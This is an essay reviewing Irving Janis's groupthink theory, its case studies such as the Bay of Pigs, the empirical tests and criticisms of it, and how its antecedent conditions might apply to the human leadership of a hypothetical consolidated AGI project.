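# Groupthink theory, its evidence, and a consolidated AGI project

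## Janis's model of groupthink

Groupthink is a theory of how small, close-knit groups of capable people make bad decisions. The Yale psychologist Irving Janis published it in 1971 and developed it in books published in 1972 and 1982. He argued that in some groups, members want to agree so strongly that they fail to assess the alternatives realistically. Janis worked mainly from failures of American foreign policy, especially the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Textbooks in psychology, management and political science have taught the theory ever since, though researchers still disagree about how much of it is true.

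The theory bears on the debate over whether to consolidate the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work that people can. Several published proposals would replace the competing developers in a country, or in a coalition of countries, with one project that a government controls or sponsors. The project's leaders would have to decide repeatedly, and probably in secret, whether its newest system is safe enough to keep training and to trust with the project's own research. There is no public sign of such a project as of December 2026, so nobody can study its meetings, but one can still ask how many of the conditions that Janis blamed for groupthink it would meet.

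### Where the word and the theory came from

Whyte (1952) coined the word "groupthink" before Janis developed his theory. In *Groupthink*, an essay for the business magazine *Fortune*, he used it to describe "a rationalized conformity", meaning an open belief that the group's values are right and good as well as convenient. He distinguished this from instinctive conformity, which he considered a permanent human failing. He drew his evidence from American culture at large, including Herman Wouk's novel *The Caine Mutiny*, in which a naval officer relieves an incompetent captain during a typhoon and saves the ship. The novel's young hero concludes that the officer was wrong to do it. Critics and readers agreed, and Whyte took their agreement as a sign of this conformity.

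According to the Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, Janis came to the subject after reading about the Bay of Pigs. He could not see how people as intelligent as President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had fallen for the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) plan. While teaching a seminar on small groups, he suggested that the men in the White House might have behaved like the ordinary citizens in the groups he studied, who tended to seek agreement when solidarity was high.

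Janis first published the idea in November 1971 in *Groupthink*, an article for *Psychology Today*. He described a mode of thinking that sets in "when concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that the members stop weighing other options realistically. Concurrence-seeking is the tendency to look for agreement instead of testing a plan, and the rest of the theory depends on it. Janis modelled the word "groupthink" on the "newspeak" of George Orwell's novel *1984* and meant it to sound unpleasant. His groupthink happens inside one decision-making group, so it is much narrower than Whyte's, which was a philosophy spreading through a whole society. Later writers on management mostly followed Janis. Pol, Bridgman and Cummings investigated in *Whyte-Out* how Whyte's contribution dropped out of the field's history.

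Janis also distinguished groupthink from compliance, in which members who privately doubt a proposal agree in public for fear of punishment. In his account, members of a cohesive group feel accepted and so have less reason to fear speaking up. Groupthink still grows with cohesion, even without bullying, because each member feels an inner compulsion to avoid disunity and comes to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound. Psychologists call this internalisation.

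### From conditions to outcome

Janis's 1982 model is a causal sequence. As Rose (2011) describes it in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, certain antecedent conditions lead to concurrence-seeking, which produces observable symptoms of groupthink and of defective decision-making. A group that shows these symptoms is unlikely to achieve a successful outcome.

Antecedent conditions are features of the group or its situation that make groupthink more likely. Janis's final list has seven, and *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) traces when Janis added each one.

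| Antecedent condition | Meaning | Entered the list |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Members feel strongly attached to the group | 1972 |
| Insulation | Outside information and criticism do not reach the deciding group | 1972 |
| Lack of impartial leadership | The leader states a preferred option early and steers the group towards it | 1972 |
| Lack of methodical procedures | The group has no settled rules for searching out options, weighing risks and hearing objections | 1972 |
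| Homogeneity | Members share social background and ideology | 1982 |
| High stress from external threat | The group faces losses and has little hope of a better solution than the leader's | 1982 |
| Temporary low self-esteem | Recent failures, an overwhelming task or a moral dilemma have shaken the members | 1982 |

The dates in the table are for the formal list, but Janis had already written in 1971 about crises that put everyone under intense stress.

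Janis considered cohesion the only necessary condition for groupthink, but not a sufficient one. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes the other six conditions as secondary. Four are structural faults of the organisation (insulation, partial leadership, missing procedures, homogeneity), and two are features of the situation. In this model, a close-knit group becomes dangerous when its organisation is faulty or when it is under strain. Janis thought that a group with well-defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry would probably decide better than any of its members alone. Because groupthink requires cohesion, a committee of mutual enemies may decide very badly without its failure counting as groupthink.

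Janis thought that strain pushes a close group towards agreement because disagreement is painful. Once members see that they differ about whether a plan is too risky, each has to face the possibility of a serious error and look for better information. Unanimity spares them this, since people who respect one another tend to assume that a view they share is true. Agreement is even more tempting when the decision is emotionally charged, as decisions about war are. Aldag explains that Janis called the thinking these decisions provoke "hot" and expected it to end in defensive avoidance, in which people search carelessly, distort the meaning of warnings and forget selectively. Members who doubt that a policy is decent also rely more on the group to reassure them that they are decent people.

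The eight symptoms are the signs by which an observer might recognise this happening. Janis sorted them into three types:

- Overestimation of the group: an illusion of invulnerability, which encourages members to take extraordinary risks, and an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality.
- Closed-mindedness: collective rationalisation, by which members explain warnings away, and stereotyped views of opponents as too evil, weak or stupid to take seriously.
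- Pressure towards uniformity: self-censorship of doubts; an illusion of unanimity, since members take silence for consent; direct pressure on anyone who dissents; and self-appointed "mindguards", members who shield the leader or the group from unwelcome information.

The symptoms reinforce one another. Self-censorship, for example, helps create the illusion of unanimity, which gives doubters another reason to keep quiet.

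The next step in Janis's model is defective decision-making. The group surveys too few alternatives and too few of its objectives, does not examine the risks of its preferred choice, and does not reconsider the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, processes what it finds with a bias towards its preferred plan, and makes no contingency plans. Janis's books list these seven defects; his 1971 article lists six, omitting the incomplete survey of objectives. The defects make a bad outcome more likely, but luck also affects the outcome, so a bad result is weak evidence of a bad process.

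### The cases behind the model

Janis got his lists by studying cases. According to Esser, the 1972 book compared four American fiascoes with two successes. The fiascoes were Admiral Husband Kimmel's failure to prepare Pearl Harbor for a Japanese attack in 1941, President Truman's decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs, and President Johnson's escalation of the Vietnam War between 1964 and 1967. The successes were the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe after the Second World War and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

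In 1982 Janis added the Watergate cover-up, in which President Nixon and his aides tried to hide the White House's part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters. He considered it his best example. The psychologist Bertram Raven had argued in 1974 that Nixon's circle of twelve had no team spirit and that only loyalty to Nixon and the desire to belong held it together. Had Janis accepted this, his best example would have lacked cohesion, the one condition he called necessary. He replied that the real deciding group was five men, who were on good terms while they made the crucial decisions. He may have been right, but the model gives analysts some freedom to find cohesion by choosing whom to count as part of the group.

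### The Bay of Pigs, link by link

President Eisenhower had authorised the operation in 1960, and when Kennedy took office in January 1961 the CIA was training Cuban exiles in Guatemala to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of the declassified documents, records that Kennedy and his advisers discussed the plan in a series of meetings from late January, and that on 11 March he rejected a landing near the town of Trinidad as too openly American. Four days later the CIA proposed a quieter site, the Bay of Pigs, where about a thousand exiles were to land in April.

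Most of the antecedent conditions are easy to find. As evidence of insulation, Janis cited three officials outside the inner circle who learned of the plan and objected strongly: Undersecretary of State Chester Bowles, the information chief Edward R. Murrow, and Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau. Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass on their objections. Janis granted that Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but as leader Kennedy also let the CIA's representatives dominate every meeting and rebut each doubt immediately. The group was also under time pressure. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that time was working against the United States in Cuba, and Richard Bissell, the CIA official behind the plan, wrote that he could not hold the exile force together beyond early April.

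Other conditions fit less well. The advisers had served together for under three months, a short time to build strong cohesion, and the new administration had no recent failure to lower its self-esteem. The group also had some procedures. Kennedy ordered several reassessments and the Joint Chiefs evaluated the plan in writing, although most of this work was about how to improve the CIA's project, not whether to pursue it.

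Concurrence-seeking is clearest in the conduct of Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff. In a memorandum of 11 February, summarised in a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, he warned Kennedy that nothing could disguise American complicity and that the invasion would destroy the world's goodwill towards the new administration. Yet in the meetings, by his own account, he raised only "a few timid questions". He later wrote of a "curious atmosphere of assumed consensus". That consensus was an illusion, since according to Janis even Kennedy, Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara held widely differing assumptions about the invasion.

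The 1971 article offers evidence from the Bay of Pigs for seven of the eight symptoms. The advisers had an illusion of invulnerability, thinking they could keep America's role secret even after the plan leaked. They passed over the moral question: when Senator William Fulbright came to a meeting and spoke against the plan, Kennedy moved to the next item without asking for reactions. They stereotyped Castro as having a feeble air force and a weak army, and as unable to put down an uprising. Schlesinger censored himself, and the others mistook the silence for unanimity. Kennedy applied pressure, perhaps without meaning to, when he polled the members one by one and skipped Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew. Rusk acted as a mindguard, as did Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and Attorney General, who took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him that the President had made up his mind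 and needed everyone's help. For the eighth symptom, collective rationalisation, Janis used evidence from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor.

Defects in the decision-making followed. Rusk's proposal to delay and first build support among the Latin American states lapsed. The Joint Chiefs had warned on 3 February that success depended on how much support the invaders found among Cubans, but the CIA went ahead without finding out how much to expect. After the failure, the CIA's Inspector General, Lyman Kirkpatrick, concluded in a secret survey that the agency had no intelligence evidence that Cubans in significant numbers would join the invasion (summarised in National Security Archive, 2026).

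The missing contingency plan is the most striking defect. Kennedy had liked an early version of the project partly because a beaten force could escape into the mountains and fight on as guerrillas. On 29 March he asked whether this was still possible at the new site, and Bissell told him that it was not and that the force would have to withdraw. Yet according to the State Department, the official inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor found that when the President and his senior officials approved the landing, they were strongly influenced by the assumption that the force could still fight on as guerrillas.

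The exiles landed on 17 April. A first air raid two days earlier had destroyed only part of Castro's air force, and Kennedy, on Rusk's advice, had postponed the second. Castro's remaining planes sank two supply ships on the first morning, and by 19 April the brigade was out of ammunition.

The case fits the chain well, which is unsurprising because Janis worked out the symptoms from this case and a handful of others. It therefore illustrates the theory but cannot test it. Much of the evidence about the mood in the room also comes from *A Thousand Days*, the memoir by Schlesinger, who had reason to dwell on the atmosphere that had kept him silent. The link between the group's deliberations and the operation's failure is open to dispute. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the operation's paramilitary chief, wrote in May 1961 that the cancelled air strikes had doomed it. Kennedy cancelled them to hide American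 involvement, after the advisory group had done its work.

### What the declassified records changed

Many of the government's papers on the Bay of Pigs invasion were still secret when Janis wrote. In 1998 the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the decisions on the invasion and on Vietnam using declassified documents, oral histories and newer memoirs, and doubted that groupthink was the main cause of either. He argued that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options chiefly by the political consequences, especially the losses and the damage to their reputations that they wanted to avoid. Kramer allowed that both decisions may have been seriously flawed, but he attributed the flaws more to how the two presidents construed their choices than to group dynamics such as the members' efforts to preserve their unity. Rose classes the result as evidence of political considerations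 and not necessarily of groupthink.

Much in the documents supports this account. Kennedy wanted Castro gone and, according to the State Department's summary of the record, did not want the embarrassment of disbanding the exile army and being accused of throwing away perhaps the last good chance to keep Cuba from Communism. General Gray's notes of a meeting on 6 April, printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, show Kennedy asking for the last date on which he could cancel, what he would do with the force if he did, and whether a preliminary air strike would raise the alarm. These questions suggest that he was weighing the risks of both courses, rather than being lulled by his friends.

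Another rereading blames miscommunication between organisations. After studying declassified papers and interviewing participants, the historian Piero Gleijeses argued that the CIA and the White House each assumed they were speaking the same language, when they were speaking "utterly different tongues" (Gleijeses, 1995). A historian writing for the CIA takes up his point, noting that Kennedy's people believed a failing brigade could disperse into the countryside. This misunderstanding explains the guerrilla assumption at least as well as groupthink does. Kirkpatrick was harsher on the CIA, his own agency, and concluded that its officials had misled the White House about the chances of success.

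Kramer's version explains why Kennedy wanted the invasion to go ahead. It does not by itself explain why Rusk held back three objections, or why the President's brother told Schlesinger to stop pushing. But it makes those acts look less like Janis's picture of friends protecting the unity of a team, and more like subordinates helping a leader carry out a decision he has already made. Schlesinger's silence also fits this reading, because he never stopped doubting the plan and so was complying, not internalising the group's view. Esser reports that a 1989 reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley also classified the Bay of Pigs as a case of compliance.

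The dispute is about whether a better discussion would have led Kennedy to cancel the Bay of Pigs invasion. Janis's account implies that it probably would have, and his best evidence is that Kennedy handled the missile crisis so differently eighteen months later. On Kramer's account, a better discussion would have helped only by changing Kennedy's estimate of how much cancelling would hurt him.

### Janis's rule for diagnosis

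People soon began using the word "groupthink" more loosely than the theory allows. Aldag notes that writers have blamed groupthink for events ranging from the Salem witch trials to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, often on the basis of one or two symptoms, and sometimes by a circular argument that counts any group process before a bad outcome as groupthink. In a 1989 book that Aldag quotes, Janis warned that finding "a few of the eight tell-tale symptoms" is not enough. He held that an analyst has to find practically all of them, as well as the antecedent conditions and the defects in the decision.

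Janis required "practically all" of the symptoms, which allows for an exception like Watergate, his best example, where he found seven of the eight and only the belief in the group's own morality was missing. The rule still excludes most casual uses of the term. A domineering chairman and one silent doubter are not enough for groupthink, however terrible the decision. Even a full set of symptoms makes groupthink only a possible explanation, and an analyst still has to rule out others. In the Bay of Pigs case, Kennedy's group comes close to satisfying the rule, but Kramer could still explain much of what happened by politics.

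The rule is even more restrictive for a consolidated AGI project. Its decisions about whether to trust a new system would surely be "hot" in Janis's sense, so the theory would apply. But an analyst can identify only the antecedent conditions from a published design. The symptoms and defects appear in actual meetings, so even if a design met all seven conditions, that would show a raised risk of groupthink but not that groupthink would occur.

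## Tests of the model as a whole

Janis built his model from cases he had chosen himself, so testing it requires other cases, other judges or controlled experiments. "Groupthink" was in *Webster's New Collegiate Dictionary* by 1975, but Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of it, roughly one a year. Most of those studies looked at one or two conditions and a few symptoms. A handful tested several links in the causal chain at once, and they are the best evidence on whether Janis's whole sequence describes how groups go wrong.

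### The link from process to outcome

The last step in the model is the claim that groups that decide badly tend to get bad results. Janis helped test this claim in *Decision Making during International Crises* (Herek, Janis and Huth, 1987), which covers 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. He and his coauthors scored each crisis for the seven defects of decision-making, and outside experts rated each outcome for its effect on vital US interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with more defects in the decision process tended to end worse for the United States and to heighten conflict.

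Different people judged the process and the outcome, which helps, but the scorers still depended on written accounts of crises whose endings were well known. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, checked the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, and argued that new evidence made the study's sources look incomplete. He thought this put the study's conclusions and scoring criteria in doubt. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) took up the same case in the next article of the same journal issue, *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The argument matters beyond this one case because the missile crisis was Janis's main example of a group deciding well.

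In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) avoided some of this trouble by studying 31 new decisions, made between 1975 and 1993 and all from outside the earlier period. They defined each feature of the process, coded the cases from published material, and collected outcome ratings from 21 foreign policy experts. Group structure and the quality of information processing were each related to both kinds of outcome. Stress and lack of time made very little difference to outcomes or to how well the group processed information. In their book *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, which covers 39 cases from nine administrations, they again concluded that the decision process significantly affects the result.

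The link between decision process and outcome is the best supported in the model, but also the least distinctive. Almost any theory of decision-making would predict that leaders who search carefully for information do better on average than leaders who don't. To show that groupthink causes a bad process, researchers have to test the earlier links in the model.

### Janis's cases read again

In 1979, the psychologist Philip Tetlock made an early attempt to test the model, using public statements by the leaders in five of Janis's original cases. He expected groupthink to make leaders talk about the issues more simplistically, praise their own side more and disparage their opponents more. The first two predictions held, but the third did not. Tetlock suspected that public statements were too crude a measure of how leaders really saw their enemies. That may be true, but the same doubt applies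 to the two predictions that held, because leaders also simplify and praise their own side to persuade.

McCauley, whose 1989 reanalysis of the Bay of Pigs was discussed earlier, examined all seven cases in Janis's 1982 book. He split the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's group quickly settled on a tough military response, which McCauley counted as groupthink, and then carefully considered what form the response should take, choosing a naval blockade. That gave him six groupthink decisions and two good ones. He checked each for eight antecedent conditions, one more than Janis listed.

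Watergate had all eight conditions. Vietnam and the first missile decision had six, the Bay of Pigs and North Korea five, and Pearl Harbor only three. Of the good decisions, the blockade had five and the Marshall Plan four. Kennedy's group therefore met as many conditions when it chose the blockade as when it approved the Bay of Pigs. All eight decisions involved a cohesive group and an external threat, so these two conditions could not separate good decisions from bad. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) added up the other six. They were present 21 times out of 36 (58 per cent) across the groupthink decisions and 5 times out of 12 (42 per cent) across the good ones. Without Watergate, the groupthink figure falls to 50 per cent. With so few cases, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

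The total number of conditions predicted little, but McCauley found that some individual conditions did better, the best predictors of groupthink being insulation, a leader who promoted a preferred option, and homogeneity. Janis had described groupthink as internalisation, in which members come to believe the group's view, and McCauley found this in four of the six groupthink decisions. In the other two, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, he found compliance, in which members go along despite their objections. He suggested that compliance may be more likely when members come from different backgrounds. If members are only complying, the task is to get them to voice their objections, but a group that has internalised its view may have none left and would need to hear from outsiders. However, McCauley worked from Janis's own descriptions of the cases, so he could find only what Janis had thought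 worth recording.

Esser considers a 1992 study by Tetlock and four colleagues the most rigorous of the case analyses. They studied Janis's seven cases and three others he had named as likely examples: Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, President Ford's military rescue of the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized in 1975, and President Carter's failed attempt in 1980 to rescue the American hostages in Iran. For each book or article about a case, the researchers used a method called a Q-sort to describe the group as the writer saw it. In a Q-sort, a person arranges a fixed set of cards, each with a statement about how a group works, from least to most characteristic of the group. This produces a pattern of numbers, which the researchers could compare with patterns drawn up in advance for an ideal case of groupthink, for other kinds of bad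 decision-making and for careful, "vigilant" decision-making.

The sorts matched Janis's classification of all seven of his cases, five as groupthink and two as vigilant. Chamberlain's cabinet also fit the groupthink pattern, but the two rescues did not. The Iranian case is especially awkward for the theory because the mission was a disaster, yet the sorts indicated that the group had deliberated fairly well. A 1984 narrative study by another author, using a less disciplined method, had found all eight symptoms of groupthink in the decision to launch the mission. Esser sides with Tetlock's team. If they are right, a vigilant group can still fail badly, and a writer who looks for the eight symptoms after a failure can find them where they hardly existed.

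Tetlock's team also tested the causal chain with LISREL, a statistical technique that fits a network of causes and effects to the correlations among variables and estimates the strength of each link. They found strong links from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to defects in the decision. The links from cohesion and from a stressful situation to concurrence-seeking were weak, so they suggested a simpler model without those two conditions.

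This is the strongest evidence for the middle of Janis's causal chain, but it comes from only ten events. The historians and journalists who described them knew how each had ended, and some may have read Janis.

### Which conditions count

In *Antecedents of groupthink*, Schafer and Crichlow (1996) re-examined the 19 crises from the 1987 study and identified five causes of defects in decision-making: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical procedures, overestimation of the group, closed-mindedness, and pressure towards uniformity. Only the first two are antecedent conditions on Janis's list. The other three are his types of symptom, which Schafer and Crichlow treated as antecedents. Group homogeneity and a recent failure did not correlate with faulty decision-making.

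Set side by side, the three studies that compared conditions across cases look like this.

| Condition | McCauley, 8 decisions | Tetlock and colleagues, 10 cases | Schafer and Crichlow, 19 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive leadership | Among the best predictors | Strong, in a combined measure of structural faults | Predicts defects |
| Lack of methodical procedures | Not among the best predictors | Strong, in the same combined measure | Predicts defects |
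| Insulation | Among the best predictors | Strong, in the same combined measure | Not among the five predictors |
| Homogeneity | Among the best predictors | Strong, in the same combined measure | No correlation |
| Cohesion | Present in every case | Weak | Not among the five predictors |
| External threat | Present in every case | Weak, in a combined measure of the situation | Not among the five predictors |
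| Recent failure or low self-esteem | Did not predict | Weak, in the same combined measure | No correlation |

Faults in how a group is organised generally predict groupthink, while the members' closeness and the stress they are under mostly do not. Esser found a similar pattern in laboratory experiments on single conditions, with fairly consistent support for directive leadership, some for poor procedures, and little or none for cohesion. The jury in the 1984 trial of the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking also fits the pattern. It met five of the seven conditions for groupthink, but it had methodical procedures and no domineering leader. Neck and Moorhead, who studied the jury in 1992, found none of the symptoms and attributed this mainly to the procedures.

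There are reasons to be cautious about both halves of this pattern. Directive leadership may predict so well partly because of how researchers define it. As Aldag and Fuller point out, a leader who pushes a favourite plan and closes off discussion will, almost by definition, leave the group with an incomplete survey of the alternatives. Cohesion may predict so badly because it hardly varies, since a president's inner circle is nearly always fairly close. If cohesion is necessary for groupthink, as Janis held, a sample of only cohesive groups cannot show its effect. This explanation is more convincing for the case studies than for the experiments, where researchers did vary cohesion, if only weakly.

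The studies are also not independent. McCauley's cases and most of Tetlock's come from Janis, and a team that included Janis had already scored Schafer and Crichlow's crises. The 2002 study is the main outside check, and it also found that structure mattered and the situation hardly did.

The pattern is convenient for assessing a consolidated AGI project, because a published design usually specifies who leads, who may see which information and who reviews decisions, but can't show whether the future directors will like one another.

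### The whole model in the laboratory

In laboratory studies, researchers create the conditions themselves and don't know the outcome in advance, but the groups are usually students working on invented problems.

Moorhead and Montanari ran an early study of several links in the model in 1986. Teams of business students competed in a management simulation and then answered questionnaires. The researchers used the answers to trace paths from three conditions (cohesion, insulation and leadership) through four symptoms and two defects to the quality of the decision. Insulated teams discussed fewer alternatives and made worse decisions, as Janis would have expected. But cohesive teams censored themselves less and discussed more alternatives, the opposite of the prediction. Moorhead and Montanari acknowledged that their data did not strongly support the hypothesis, but thought they had found enough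 significant relationships to justify more work.

The most complete test came 14 years later, when Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, measured all 24 variables in the model. Park videotaped 64 four-person groups, formed for the study, as they role-played a decision-making scenario, and used the tapes to test 23 predicted relationships. Two came out as predicted. According to Aldag, seven of the others were statistically significant in the wrong direction. Park concluded that the predictions were only partially correct, which Aldag considers a remarkably gentle reading.

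Some arithmetic supports Aldag. If none of the 23 relationships were real, the conventional 5 per cent threshold would still produce about one significant result by chance, and it would be as likely to contradict the theory as to support it. Two confirmations are hardly better than that, but seven reversals are far more than chance would explain, so something in Park's groups systematically produced the opposite of what Janis predicted. The setting may be responsible, because strangers who feel a little closer to one another may be more willing to talk. That would also explain why Moorhead and Montanari's cohesive teams spoke up more. Janis was writing about people who already belonged to a valued inner circle and feared losing their place in it. Park's experiment is therefore strong evidence that the model is not a general law of small groups, but weaker evidence about a group like a war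 cabinet.

Testing every combination of conditions may be impractical, because seven conditions, each present or absent, make 128 combinations. Ten groups of four for each combination would require more than 5,000 participants, about 20 times as many as Park had, and the researchers would still need an ethical way to make them afraid. Turner and Pratkanis attribute the shortage of research partly to the number of variables and the vagueness of the theory. They found no published support for a strict reading, on which groupthink occurs only when all the conditions are present, or for an additive reading, on which it gets worse with each condition added. The evidence fits best with what they call a liberal reading, on which the result depends on the particular set of conditions in each situation. If so, the number of conditions a project would meet is a poor guide to its danger, and it would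 be more informative to ask which ones it would meet.

### What the critics object to

Aldag and Fuller made the most thorough case against the theory. They reported that no study had fully tested the model or produced results that were all consistent with it. Several of their objections concern how the theory's supporters gathered evidence.

Most of that evidence comes from looking back at fiascoes. As Aldag and Fuller note, studying only fiascoes reveals little about their causes, because successful groups may have shared the same features. Janis did include two successes, but McCauley's count shows how much they resembled the failures. Even careful studies have this problem. Esser and a colleague coded 88 statements from the official report on the Challenger space shuttle launch and found twice as many pointing towards groupthink as away from it, but they had no comparison case and conceded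 that any theory of poor decision-making might have fitted as well.

Knowing the outcome also distorts the coding. Aldag and Fuller cite experiments in which people who learned that a group had failed inferred that its process had been bad. A coder who knows how the Bay of Pigs ended is likely to read a quiet meeting as suppressed dissent, but might read the same quiet before a success as a sign of good preparation. Hensley and Griffin set strict coding rules in their 1986 study of Kent State University's decision to build a gymnasium extension near the site where National Guardsmen had shot student protesters in 1970. They required at least two examples for each condition or symptom, never used an example twice, and dropped evidence that another source disputed. They still found all seven conditions and seven of the eight symptoms. Such rules make coders less likely to count a stray remark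 as a symptom, but they cannot remove the bias that comes from knowing about the controversy that followed.

A further objection is that the symptoms may not occur together. Calling them symptoms implies one underlying condition, so groups that show one should tend to show the others. When Moorhead and Montanari analysed questionnaire answers from 197 people, the eight symptoms fell into four clusters, one of which combined belief in the group's morality with unanimity and rationalisation. Esser analysed 284 people's answers to a commercial questionnaire, the Groupthink Index, and found three clusters that do not match Janis's types.

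The Index is less consistent than its overall reliability figure suggests. Its overall score had a Cronbach's alpha of .70, which is usually considered acceptable. Alpha runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently people answer questions meant to capture the same thing, but it rises with the number of questions. By the standard formula, .70 on the Index's 40 questions implies an average correlation of only about .06 between the answers to any two of them. The scores for the individual symptoms had reliabilities between .02 and .46, too low to use. Either the questionnaire is poor or people do not experience the eight symptoms as separate things, and nobody has yet shown which.

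### The label and the Covid response

The critics' remaining complaint is that the term is used loosely. British arguments over the Covid-19 pandemic are a recent example. In 2021 Dominic Cummings, formerly chief adviser to Prime Minister Boris Johnson, used the word "groupthink" 15 times while telling two parliamentary committees what had gone wrong. In their own report, the House of Commons' *Coronavirus* (2021), the committees blamed "a degree of groupthink" for making Britain less open than it should have been to approaches taken elsewhere. Independent SAGE, a group of scientists organised outside the official advisory system, quoted the passage.

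The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (July 2024) went further and attributed much of the country's poor preparation to groupthink. Officials had agreed that Britain was well prepared, had planned in effect only for influenza, and had hardly considered measures such as restrictions on contact. All of this may be true, and it did harm, but it does not match Janis's theory, which is about one cohesive group facing a crisis. The Inquiry described a consensus among officials, experts and ministers across the Cabinet Office, the health department and the devolved administrations, during years of peacetime planning. It also classed groupthink as a cognitive bias, a systematic error in thinking, whereas Janis meant pressures that arise between people. A summary by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health-service trusts, describes groupthink as people in a group tending "to think about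 the same things in the same way", a definition that would cover any profession with shared training.

The Inquiry allowed that perhaps no one had thought about the neglected problems at all, in which case there were no doubts to suppress.

Three social psychologists, Stephen Reicher, John Drury and Alexander Haslam, had already objected to the groupthink explanation in The BMJ's *Why "groupthink" detracts from an explanation of the organisational failures* (2021). They argued that it excuses the people responsible. If close groups are naturally irrational, nobody in particular is to blame, and nobody asks how Johnson led, what he rewarded and what his government believed. They pointed out that many tight-knit groups welcome criticism and treat speaking up as loyalty, so an explanation has to cover a group's norms and who set them. Two of the three sat on official advisory bodies during the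 pandemic, but all wrote in a personal capacity and their argument does not depend on inside knowledge. Later findings support it. Markson's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), in Civil Service World, reported that the Inquiry's second report described a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of government and laid most of the blame on Johnson and on Cummings himself. That account is hard to reconcile with the warm, trusting inner circle of Janis's theory.

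Aldag does not object to people using "groupthink" to mean just too much eagerness to agree, provided they realise that the idea is older than Janis. In 1932 Richard Schanck wrote of "pluralistic ignorance", in which each member privately disagrees but stays silent, supposing that no one else does. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed that people will go along with a majority that is plainly wrong. Evidence that eagerness to agree is dangerous supports Schanck and Asch, but it supports Janis only if the rest of his causal chain is also present.

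### How defenders reply

Esser reviewed the evidence 26 years after Janis's first article and concluded that it was too early to judge the theory because most tests had been poor. The 11 laboratory studies he reviewed used nearly as many different tasks, and several asked groups only to rank options that the researchers supplied, so those groups had little chance to overlook one. He thought it premature to demand that a single study confirm the whole model, because researchers had not agreed on how to create cohesion in a laboratory or built a reliable measure of groupthink's symptoms.

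He also defended a looser standard of diagnosis. He treated groupthink as a syndrome, which an analyst can identify more confidently as more of its elements appear, and some elements will be irrelevant to some cases. A group with no enemy has nobody to stereotype, for example, and a group with no outside sources of information has little for a mindguard to keep out. This is reasonable in medicine, where doctors often diagnose from incomplete signs. But Janis himself asked for practically all the symptoms, and if a few are enough, the diagnosis could fit most groups that reach agreement, since they will show common symptoms such as a shared belief in the decision. Aldag and Fuller therefore ask which features are peculiar to groupthink, and suggest that self-censorship and mindguards distinguish it better than confidence or pressure for consensus.

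Turner and Pratkanis are more critical of the original model and revise part of it. They think researchers misunderstood cohesion by treating it as how much the members like one another. In their version, groupthink is a group's effort to protect a positive image of itself when something threatens that image, so the members must at least see themselves as a group. Students may not see themselves as a group even if an experimenter has told them they will get on well. The revision would explain many of the failed experiments on cohesion. It also predicts, as Janis's version does not, that a group should think more clearly if it has some way to fail without disgrace. Turner's team reported an experiment in which this happened.

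In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron defended the theory against the failed experiments. As Rose recounts it, Baron argued that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of settings than Janis envisaged. If so, researchers running the usual experiment would find little difference between the groups, because the comparison group would also suppress dissent and overrate its own judgment, even without the special conditions. Baron's argument keeps the symptoms but gives up the antecedent conditions, which makes it much less useful for predicting which groups are in danger. It would imply that a consolidated AGI project and a rival company's safety committee are both at risk of groupthink.

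### Rival accounts

Aldag and Fuller proposed replacing groupthink with a general model of group problem-solving. They objected that Janis's model assumes that a group meets to reach the best decision and that its members share that goal. Real committees also meet to win commitment to a plan, keep a leader satisfied or advance one faction. Aldag and Fuller's model treats agreement neutrally, since it may be a virtue when the majority is right, and allows for factors such as the group's norms, the leader's power, the nature of the task and how long the group has worked together. It is probably closer to how committees behave, but it is much less specific, which makes it hard to refute.

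The Dutch political scientist Paul 't Hart divided groupthink into two types. In collective avoidance, a group that expects to fail draws together to escape the stress, roughly as Janis described. In collective overoptimism, a group sees a chance of great success and persuades itself to take a risky course. His example of overoptimism was the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. He argued that even without team spirit, the officials' strong ties to the leader were enough to produce "anticipatory compliance", in which subordinates act on what they suppose the leader wants without waiting for an order. 't Hart and his colleagues expected that holding members personally accountable would help an avoidant group but not an overoptimistic one, whose members do not expect to have anything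 to answer for. In *Beyond Groupthink* (1997), a collection that 't Hart edited with Eric Stern and Bengt Sundelius, contributors moved further from treating groupthink as a single syndrome and towards analysing each policy group in its context.

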